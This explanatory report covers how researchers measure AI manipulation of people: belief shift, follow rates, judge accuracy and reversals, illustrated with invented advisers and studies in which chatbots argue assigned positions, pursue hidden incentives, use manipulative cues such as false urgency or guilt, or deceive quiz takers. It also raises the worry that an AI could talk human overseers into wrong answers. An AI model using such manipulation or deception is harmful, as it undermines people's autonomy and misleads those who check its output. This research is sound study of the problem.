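# Measuring manipulation in experiments on AI influence over people

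## What these experiments measure, and three test cases

Experiments on AI influence measure how much contact with an AI system changes what people say, believe or do. In a typical experiment, researchers recruit several hundred to several thousand people online to chat with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Gemini. They instruct the model to argue for a position, then compare the participants' answers after the chat with those of people who had no such conversation.

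Researchers run these experiments because of two worries. The first is that a persuasive chatbot could shift the public's votes, investments or health choices on behalf of whoever writes its instructions. The second is that many plans in AI safety research rely on people to check the output of systems that know more than they do, and these checks offer little protection if the system can talk the checker into a wrong answer.

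Papers in this field use different names for the same roles, so this report uses one set of terms. The *judge* is the person whose answer, belief or confidence the researchers measure. The *adviser* is the AI (in some studies a human) that tries to influence the judge, and the *assigned position* is the answer or stance the adviser has to argue for. The *follow rate*, which some papers call compliance, is the share of cases in which the judge's final answer or stance matches the assigned position.

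Researchers could also study the AI alone, by counting persuasive or deceptive passages in its output, which is cheaper and more common. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that this falls short because how well an argument works depends on who reads it, what that person already thought and how long the exchange goes on. Gausen defines influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have, so the experimental design is mostly meant to find out what would otherwise have happened.

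### The common design

The experimenters first record the judge's *prior*, which is what the judge believes before the adviser speaks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) recorded it as a position on a scale from 0 to 100. This Google DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recorded a verdict of true or false, plus a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

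Some studies skip this step and estimate the prior from other people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A fifth of them worked alone, and the study used their scores to estimate how the rest would have done without an adviser.

An experiment needs either to ask each judge for an answer beforehand or to use a separate comparison group because, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a judge who ends on the right answer may have already known it. They asked each judge beforehand, so they could count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. A separate group gives only averages, in which those changes offset each other. But asking first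 probably has a drawback too, because someone who has just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

Next, the experimenters assign the adviser a position at random. Liu and colleagues did this separately for each question, so the same quiz taker saw arguments for the correct answer on some questions and for the incorrect one on others. Only the adviser knew which questions were which. Without random assignment, an AI would mostly argue for what is true or what its training favours, and experimenters could not separate the adviser's influence from the effect of the answer being true. Researchers call it *consultancy* when an adviser argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers before the same judge.

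The conversation that follows is short. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in total. Participants had to complete at least two turns with the AI and could take up to ten. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five turns.

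Studies differ more in what judges know about the other side. Liu and colleagues warned their quiz takers that the partner might be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI was instructed to get people to sign a petition without revealing that aim. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested the effect of the judge's knowledge by showing a randomly chosen group of participants a warning before the chat. A follow rate measured in one of these set-ups may not hold in another.

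After the conversation, the judge answers the original question again and, in many studies, again says how confident they are. Some experimenters also test whether the judge will act on the answer. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign a petition in line with their final view, and whether they would give up part of a bonus payment for it.

Finally, the meaning of a measured effect depends on what the control group does. A comparison with people who take a quiz alone measures the effect of the whole AI conversation, while a comparison with people who chat with the same AI about something harmless isolates the effect of its argument. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had its control group chat about travel. This was a sensible choice because half of the study's twelve policy topics concerned chatbots, and merely using one could have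 changed people's views. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their effects show what an AI conversation adds to one-sided reading. A small effect in such a design can come from an unpersuasive AI or from convincing cards, and the researchers suspect that the cards partly explain their weak results on health.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

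Akbulut and colleagues use *persuasion* for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Rational persuasion*, the benign kind, openly uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. *Manipulation* is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. These categories don't include coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options.

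The scheme goes back to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024). They concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body. Most real influence is probably mixed in a similar way.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Nagging and peer pressure are obvious to their target and need not involve falsehood, yet people commonly call both manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) avoids a single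 definition and describes AI manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

DeepMind's working list of eight manipulative cues is similarly eclectic. It includes false promises and false urgency, which are forms of trickery, but also social pressure and appeals to guilt, which may contain no lie.

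### A manipulative process and a harmful outcome

Akbulut and colleagues separately measure two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* lies in the attempt itself. An adviser that tries to subvert someone's reasoning does not respect that person's autonomy, even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or action goes against the person's interests.

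In easy cases, the method of influence and its outcome are both good or both bad. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary for general readers, King (2026) contrasts an AI that supplies facts for a good health decision with one that uses fear to press a person into a bad one. But a sound argument can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded, on good grounds, to give a child a nutritious meal and can't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation can also have a good outcome. For example, invented statistics might frighten a smoker into quitting.

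To measure process, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the adviser's messages for the eight cues, and computed the share of messages with at least one, which they call *propensity*. In one condition they told the adviser to use manipulative cues, and in the other they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. To measure outcome, they compared how often participants changed their beliefs or took an action with how often the control group did. They call this *persuasive efficacy*, and elsewhere "manipulative efficacy". In a footnote, they explain that they chose the first name because the measure counts any change of belief or behaviour after the chat, which may have contained ordinary persuasion as well as manipulative cues. In their data, more manipulative cues did not reliably coincide with more changed minds.

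Belief shift, accuracy, calibration and confidence inflation are all outcome measures, and none of them can establish on its own that an adviser manipulated anyone. They are also mild stand-ins for harm. No ethics board would let experimenters persuade people to make a ruinous investment, so participants risk losing part of a small bonus instead.

### What a better-informed judge would have concluded

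A change of mind can be an improvement or a loss, so the experimenter needs a standard for telling which it is. A natural standard is what the judge would have concluded with better information and more time to think. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes the limiting case, in which the answer to aim for is the one a person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped avoid them. Philosophers call this state *reflective equilibrium*. Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for actual people.

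A control group shows what judges would have said, on average, without the adviser, which is enough to establish that the adviser influenced them. It does not show whether the adviser moved them toward the view they would hold if they knew more, because no experiment can observe that view. Outcome measures substitute for this missing comparison, and how well they can do so depends mainly on whether the question has an answer key.

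When a question has a correct answer, the experimenters know this *ground truth* and can assume that a better-informed judge would have given it. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims whose truth experts had checked against scientific articles. Carro and colleagues wrote questions on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Liu and colleagues used trivia, questions about illusions and forecasting questions, whose answers are known only after the event. Knowing the correct answers lets researchers calculate separate follow rates for correct and incorrect assigned answers. In the first experiment of Liu and colleagues, judges who talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended on its assigned answer 67.5% of the time overall, 88.6% when that answer was correct and 45.7% when it was not. Treating the correct answer as the better-informed one still rests on an assumption,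 since a judge can reach it for a bad reason, while a better-informed person would presumably have a good one.

Researchers have no answer key for political questions. Hackenburg and colleagues had AIs argue people toward set stances on 707 British political issues and could measure how far opinions moved, but no stance counted as correct. They also checked the truth of 466,769 claims the AIs made, but that measures the advisers' accuracy, not the accuracy of the judges' conclusions. The questions in the DeepMind study have no correct answers either, although they sound factual. People chose between two investment funds or two food supplements, but the researchers had invented these products, so there were no facts to check the choices against. For such questions, researchers need some other estimate of informed opinion, and Hewitt and colleagues take theirs from polls in which citizens first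 study and discuss the issue.

### Three invented advisers

Real data sets are messy, and nobody knows for certain how the advisers in them affected people's judgment. Made-up cases help show what each measure picks up, because their effects are known.

Suppose judges answer a long list of questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. An adviser argues for the right answer on a random half of the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. Judges without an adviser are right 60% of the time and are on average 60% confident in their answers. They therefore choose the position the adviser would argue for 60% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong.

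Adviser A makes judges discerning, perhaps by laying out its reasoning so plainly that they can tell a good case from a bad one. Judges side with it more often than they would have on their own when it is right, and less often when it is wrong. Adviser B makes judges agreeable, so they side with it more often whether it is right or wrong. Adviser C doesn't change anyone's answer, but it makes judges feel sure of the answer they already had.

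| | Judge takes the adviser's position when it is right | Judge takes the adviser's position when it is wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Adviser A (discerning) | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Adviser B (agreeable) | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Adviser C (certain) | 60% | 40% | 90% |

In the row without an adviser, the percentages refer to the position an adviser would have argued for.

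In these cases, confidence means the probability a judge gives to their own answer being right. With two possible answers, it should not fall below 50%, because a judge who thought the other answer more likely should switch to it. For simplicity, all judges in a given row state the same confidence on every question, whether they are right or wrong. Scales in real experiments are less precisely defined. Carro and colleagues label the ends of theirs "not at all confident" and "extremely confident", and a person who picks 50 on such a scale may not mean a 50% chance of being right.

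The table also doesn't show which methods the advisers used. B might win agreement through flattery, or by presenting more facts than anyone has time to check, and its row would look the same.

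## Belief shift toward an assigned position

Belief shift is the change in a judge's stated belief, counted as positive when it moves toward the position the adviser argued for. Most experiments on AI persuasion report some version of it, because it requires only two ratings from each judge and no answer key. Without the need for an answer key, it can be used for political and personal questions as well as factual ones. But researchers calculate it from the two ratings in several ways, and the choice can change which adviser looks most influential.

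### Ways to count a shift

Suppose a judge rates their agreement with a statement at *b₀* before the conversation and at *b₁* afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let *d* be +1 if the adviser argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against it. The judge's signed shift is then

*s* = *d* × (*b₁* − *b₀*)

A judge whose belief in a statement rises from 40 to 55 has a signed shift of +15 if the adviser argued for the statement and −15 if the adviser argued against it.

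The *mean signed shift* is the average of *s* over all judges. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out an AI's manipulative tactics during the chat. Participants without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the AI was promoting, and those with it moved 3.3 points. The average doesn't show how the movement is distributed. An adviser that moves every judge by 5 points gets the same score as one that moves a tenth of its judges by 50 points and the rest not at all.

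*Absolute shift* is the average size of the changes, regardless of their direction. It detects the influence of an adviser that moves half its judges 20 points toward the position and half 20 points away, even though the mean signed shift is zero. However, it counts a shift away from the position as much as an equal shift toward it. People also rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so the absolute shift is above zero even for an adviser with no influence.

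Researchers can also subtract the control group's average signed shift from that of the people who met the adviser. This *difference from control* removes changes that would have happened without the adviser, such as regression to the mean. Someone who usually answers about 80 but happened to answer 90 will probably answer closer to 80 next time. If the adviser always argues against the judge's starting view, this drift looks like persuasion.

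Other measures count how many people changed their belief rather than how many points they moved. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort participants by where they started. Those who began on the opposite side from the assigned position can *flip* by crossing the midpoint of 50. Those who began neutral or on the same side can *strengthen* their belief by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a person who starts at 60 has to reach 80. These counts are easy to understand but discard the size of the change, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 5 to 45 doesn't count at all. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that adapted to readings from participants' bodies, reported the signed shift and also counted participants who moved toward the chatbot's position by any amount.

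Finally, researchers can look at what people do, such as signing a petition or giving up bonus money. Actions like these take more effort or money than moving a slider, and they are closer to what people worry about. They also depend on how much they require and on how many people were already willing to act, so actions can change when beliefs don't, or vice versa.

### Scores for the three invented advisers

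Without an adviser, judges choose the assigned position 50% of the time, averaged over cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong. Adviser A makes judges more discerning. They choose the position 10 percentage points more often when it is right and 10 points less often when it is wrong, so this average, the follow rate, stays at 50%. Adviser B makes judges more agreeable and raises the follow rate to 70%. Adviser C makes judges more certain but changes none of their answers, so the follow rate again stays at 50%.

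The other measures need individual ratings. Suppose every judge starts 60% confident in their answer, so those who favour the opposite answer rate the assigned position 40% likely to be correct. Suppose also that no more judges switch answers than the follow rates require.

| Measure | A (discerning) | B (agreeable) | C (certain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in follow rate | 0 points | +20 points | 0 points |
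| Mean signed shift | 0 points | +4 points | 0 points |
| Mean absolute shift | 12 points | 4 points | 30 points |
| Opposed judges who flip | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Agreeing judges who strengthen | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The follow rate and the mean signed shift are above zero only for B. B's signed shift is small because judges who change sides move only from 40% to 60% confidence in the assigned position. Absolute shift is largest for C, which changes nobody's answer, and smallest for B. C also gets a perfect score for strengthened beliefs, because judges who already agreed with the position go from 60% to 90%. Judges who disagreed become more confident in their own answer by the same amount, but this measure excludes them. A converts some opponents when it is right and loses as many supporters when it is wrong, but only the conversions count as flips.

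Splitting the results by whether the assigned position is right solves only part of the problem. The follow rate then separates A from C, because A's judges follow the position more often than C's when it is right and less often when it is wrong. The mean signed shift still doesn't separate them, because for both advisers it is +6 points when the position is right and −6 when it is wrong. A's judges change some of their answers, while C's only become more confident in answers that were already right more often than not.

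### The DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one each on policy, finance and health in three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In the policy experiments, participants considered a national issue, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between a stronger food supplement with more side effects and a gentler one.

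About a third of the participants read the one-sided cards. Another third talked with the AI under *explicit steering*, where it was instructed to use manipulative cues. The rest talked with it under *non-explicit steering*, where it had a covert goal but was forbidden to deceive them.

The paper gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio here is the odds in an AI group divided by the odds among card readers, so a value of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards. In finance, 99 of 588 eligible card readers (17%) strengthened their belief, compared with 316 of 644 people under explicit steering (49%). The odds ratio is 4.76, although the share of people who strengthened their belief was only about three times as large. The table shows all the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

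| Subject | AI's instructions | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Commitment in principle (petition or advice session) | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Explicit steering | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| | Non-explicit steering | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Explicit steering | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
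| | Non-explicit steering | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Explicit steering | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| | Non-explicit steering | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The AI had its largest effects in finance, where 65% of opposed participants flipped under explicit steering, compared with 35% with the cards. In policy, the figures were about 49% and 31%. In health, the AI without explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

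Effects on behaviour were smaller. In the policy experiments, 40% of people under explicit steering agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of card readers. The clearest effect on money was in finance, where 62% staked some of a bonus on their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% of card readers. This measure is hard to interpret as influence toward the assigned position, because participants bet on their own final strategy. Someone who rejected the AI's advice and felt sure of a different split could also stake the bonus. An adviser like C, which only adds certainty, might therefore raise the figure.

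Indian participants' results also differed significantly from those of UK or US participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often in policy and health, but committed to action more often. Akbulut and colleagues pooled all three groups for these tests, including the card readers, so the differences may reflect how people in each country answer such questions rather than how strongly the AI affects them.

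In the policy chats, belief changes were about as common with explicit steering as without it, although the AI used manipulative cues more often when explicitly steered. With explicit steering, 30.3% of the AI's responses contained at least one cue, 49% of opposed participants flipped, and 56% of the others strengthened their belief. Without it, the figures were 8.8%, 46% and 55%. Across all three subjects, explicit steering had a significantly larger effect in three of twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health. Akbulut and colleagues did not report cue rates for finance and health because they had validated their automatic classifier only on policy conversations.

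Results for individual cues were also mixed. Participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the participant. These correlations do not establish which cues change beliefs. For example, the AI may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. On a set of difficult cases, the classifier agreed with human labels only 57% of the time, and such errors tend to hide real relationships. The study therefore gives little reason to count cues instead of measuring effects on people, but it doesn't show that manipulative cues have no effect.

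### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), participants asked for practical advice instead of discussing a set topic. The data set, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each picked a question, such as whether to start investing, and talked it over with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

Shen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four of them, the AI had a hidden incentive and could choose from a list of manipulative tactics. The incentive was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI, or prosocial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. For each kind of incentive, the AI tailored its advice to the participant's profile in one condition but not the other. In the remaining two conditions, the AI gave balanced advice.

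Before and after the chat, participants rated a statement that the researchers had written to fit the incentive. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. People whose AI had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of shifting toward the harmful belief as people whose AI had a prosocial one (an odds ratio of 2.01). This difference is expected because the prosocial AI was not promoting the harmful belief, so it doesn't show that harmful incentives are more persuasive than prosocial ones. Comparing their strength would require measuring how far each AI shifted people toward its own goal.

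PUPPET also shows how much absolute and signed shifts can differ. The average absolute shift was 15.7 points, but the standardised effect size of 0.148, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, suggests a net shift of only about 3 points. Some of the difference arose because harmful and prosocial AIs moved beliefs in different directions, but many people probably also changed their beliefs for reasons unrelated to the AI's goal.

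Measuring the absolute shift in belief affects how to interpret the paper's best-known result, that automated manipulation detectors fail to predict belief change. Shen and colleagues applied prompts from four earlier detection frameworks to every conversation and correlated the ratings with the size of the absolute shift. Eight of the nine ratings had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the AI was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Because the outcome was absolute, a conversation in which the participant moved away from the AI's suggestion counted as much as one in which the AI succeeded. A detector that correctly identified successful manipulation would therefore have looked less accurate than it was. For the persuasiveness rating, the paper also gives the correlation with the signed shift, which was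 even weaker, at 0.095.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the final rating directly from the conversation and the starting rating. Their predicted shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, but typical errors were 20 points or more. Some of that success may come from the starting rating alone, because a rating that starts at 95 can fall much further than it can rise.

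### Percentage points against a control group

Large political experiments usually report a difference from a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the UK AI Security Institute, used this measure to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten stances on British policy before and after chatting with an AI or a human, without being told which. Each rating was the average of three 0–100 items. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political.

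The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the final rating from the starting rating, the issue and the kind of conversation. An effect of 10 percentage points means that people's final agreement ratings were 10 points higher than those of comparable people in the control group, not that 10% more people agreed.

Ordinary people recruited online had an effect of 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points after they practised against the AI that had beaten them. The AI averaged 13.9 points over the first two experiments. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

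Average belief shifts depend on who takes part. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points for participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. Participants who already agree have less room to move up the scale, so any persuader looks weaker with them.

The shifts measured minutes after the conversations were also mostly short-lived. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

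### Changed actions without changed beliefs

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* gives reasons to doubt that beliefs are a good proxy for behaviour. In its two experiments, participants could sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on a separate page. Talking with a persuasive AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, relative to a chat on a neutral topic.

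Across versions of the AI, the effect on attitudes had little correlation with the effect on signatures (0.05 over 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 over eight persuasion strategies in the second). Of the eight strategies, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at gaining signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. With so few conditions, these data can't rule out a moderate correlation, but they make it unsafe to assume that advisers ranked by belief shift would rank the same way on behaviour.

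A plausible explanation is that the two measures detect effects on different people. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who had. Someone who already favours electoral reform can't shift much further toward it but can still be persuaded to sign, so the effect on them shows up in a behavioural measure but barely in a belief measure.

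### Honest evidence also moves beliefs

The main objection to belief shift as a measure of manipulation is that good arguments produce it too. A doctor who explains the evidence for a vaccine hopes to shift beliefs toward an assigned position, and few would call that manipulation. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford goes further and sees the persuasiveness of AI as good news, because the experiments he discusses suggest that it comes mostly from evidence and argument.

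The expert-persuader study partly supports him. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 such claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

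But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims in that study had about equally strong associations with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These findings are only correlational, since nobody assigned persuaders to be accurate or inaccurate, but they suggest that people respond to what looks like evidence, which is less reassuring than Stafford's reading. Researchers have also used AI to talk people both into and out of conspiracy beliefs, and a signed shift toward the assigned position is positive in both cases.

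Belief shift is more informative if the experimenter assigns the position at random and adds a matched honest adviser. Random assignment helps because one side may have the better case. If judges responded only to the merits, they would tend to move toward the stronger side whichever one the adviser defended, so shifts toward and away from the assigned position would largely cancel out. A positive average over both directions therefore means that the adviser's assignment influenced what people came to believe. The expert-persuader study did not assign positions at random. Its debaters chose in advance the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and all persuaders then defended those stances. The comparison between AI and humans is fair, but the 13.9 points may be partly due to the strength of the stances.

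A shift toward a randomly assigned position does not by itself establish manipulation. An honest advocate can pick true facts that favour either side, and a judge who does not allow for this selection will move toward whichever side is argued, though an ideally rational judge who knew that the position was random would expect no shift toward it on average. The experiment therefore needs an honest adviser that argues for the same position, at the same length and with the same skill, but without false claims or manipulative cues. The extra shift that the manipulative adviser produces is then a reasonable estimate of what manipulation adds.

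DeepMind's two steering conditions come fairly close to this design. For policy, explicit steering added an estimated 3 percentage points or so of flipped beliefs, which is within the range of chance. For health, the estimate is 14 points, but the two conditions were poorly matched. Participants found the health AI without explicit steering repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 under explicit steering, so the explicit instructions may just have made for a better conversation. The comparison adviser also wasn't fully honest, since it had a covert goal and used some manipulative cues.

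Even a perfect match would not show whether the judges ended up better or worse informed, because a manipulative adviser would produce the same extra shift whether it defended a true position or a false one.

### Participants who report what the study seems to want

Participants who rate a policy on a slider, hear ten minutes of argument for it and then rate it again can easily guess what the experiment is about. Some may move the slider to be helpful without having changed their minds, which looks the same as persuasion in the data. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

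A neutral control chat doesn't remove the demand effect, because a conversation about travel or recycling doesn't suggest which way participants should shift their beliefs to please the researchers. One-sided cards, like those in the DeepMind study, suggest a direction, so subtracting the control group's change may remove some of the demand effect, along with some real persuasion. Comparing two persuaders is safer still. Participants in the expert-persuader study had the same task whether they met an AI or a debater, so a wish to please should have affected both groups about equally. It could have inflated the 13.9 points, but it can't easily explain the AI's lead.

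Other researchers try to make the purpose less obvious. Shen and colleagues began with unrelated questions and later asked participants to describe in their own words whether anything had changed their view. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, placed its single belief question alongside two others, on social media and climate change. This was mainly to keep people from anchoring on their first answer, which can make the measured shift too small.

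In one condition, *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs, tells participants beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds. If participants usually report a shift mostly out of politeness, this warning should increase it. But the warning may also put people on their guard, which could offset the increase. In another condition, participants give their first belief rating before writing about their evidence for the theory, instead of afterwards. Explaining a belief can expose gaps in it, so a rating taken afterwards may already differ from what the person believed on arrival.

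Hackenburg and colleagues treat persistence as evidence of real belief change, arguing that people who were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to still differ from the control group months later. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that remained, but it barely applies to the other 11, which could have been real opinions that faded or polite answers that participants had no reason to repeat.

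Actions that cost participants money are harder to explain as politeness. In the fourth expert-persuader experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. Some participants may have donated a few pence to please the researchers, but the AI and canvasser groups had the same opportunity to do so, and neither was told whether its partner was human. Outside a paid study, people would have to be willing to start such a conversation and stay in it. The researchers warn that the sustained attention they paid for, a median of 14 minutes per political conversation, would be hard to obtain elsewhere.

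## Judge accuracy against known answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether an adviser left judges better or worse informed. *Judge accuracy* is the share of judges' final answers that are correct. If 130 of 200 final answers are correct, accuracy is 65%.

Researchers usually compare judges who met the adviser with a control group of similar judges who worked alone, and report the difference in accuracy. If judges working alone get 60% right and those who met the adviser get 65%, the adviser has added 5 points.

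### Harmful and beneficial reversals

If judges also answer before the conversation, researchers can count how many change their answer and in which direction. A *harmful reversal* is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a *beneficial reversal* is a change from wrong to right. Then

final accuracy = initial accuracy + *b* − *h*

where *b* and *h* are the numbers of beneficial and harmful reversals, each divided by the total number of cases. If *b* and *h* are equal, accuracy stays the same however large they are. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start with the right answer. An adviser that talks 20 of them out of it, and talks 20 others out of a wrong answer, leaves 60 judges right. An adviser that everyone ignores gets the same score, although the first one changed 40 people's answers.

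Many papers report reversals as rates, which need more care because the two rates have different denominators. In this example, equal numbers of judges switched in each direction, but they made up a third of those who started right and half of those who started wrong. Equal rates would have lowered accuracy, because if 30% of each group had switched, 18 right answers would have become wrong and only 12 wrong answers would have become right.

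*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) uses two rates that also take the advice into account: the share of initial errors that a person corrects when the AI is right, and the share of initially right answers that a person keeps when the AI is wrong. Someone who made no initial errors gets no score on the first rate, since they had nothing to correct.

How often people switch to an AI's correct suggestions and how often they switch to its wrong ones can each mislead when reported alone. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants saw an AI's suggestion after making their own choice. Among those with no experience of AI who also got a written explanation, 76.7% switched when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong. The explanations were convincing but did little to help these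 participants tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Reversal counts need a control group too, made up of people who answer twice without advice, because some people would change their answers anyway.

### How the invented advisers score

The table shows scores for the three invented advisers, each of which argues for the right answer half the time. The reversal counts are again calculated on the assumption that only as many judges switch as the follow rates require.

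| | No adviser | A (discerning) | B (agreeable) | C (certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the adviser is right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy when the adviser is wrong | 60% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Beneficial reversals per 100 cases | – | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmful reversals per 100 cases | – | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Overall accuracy picks out A, which belief shift could not do, but it gives B and C the same score as no adviser. B's judges gain 20 points when B is right and lose 20 when B is wrong, and this shows only in the split results or the reversal counts. No measure based on answers alone can detect C, because C's judges give the same answers as before.

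### The quiz experiment

Real advisers can have an effect much like B's. The clearest example is the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. Their paper also circulates as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, with Schoenegger as first author. In February 2025, they recruited 1,242 people from the United States and randomly assigned them to be quiz takers or persuaders. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest had an equal chance of chatting with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic.

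Each question had two possible answers and came from a pool of 54. The trivia questions were true-or-false statements, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In the illusion questions, one option was usually made up. For example, quiz takers had to say whether the Incan or the fictional "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. The forecasting questions were about the near future, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks.

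The researchers call persuasion truthful when the persuader's randomly assigned answer was correct and deceptive when it was not. The two sides could chat for up to three minutes and were told to write at least two messages each. Everyone earned £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders won another £10. The bonus gave quiz takers a financial reason not to agree just to be polite.

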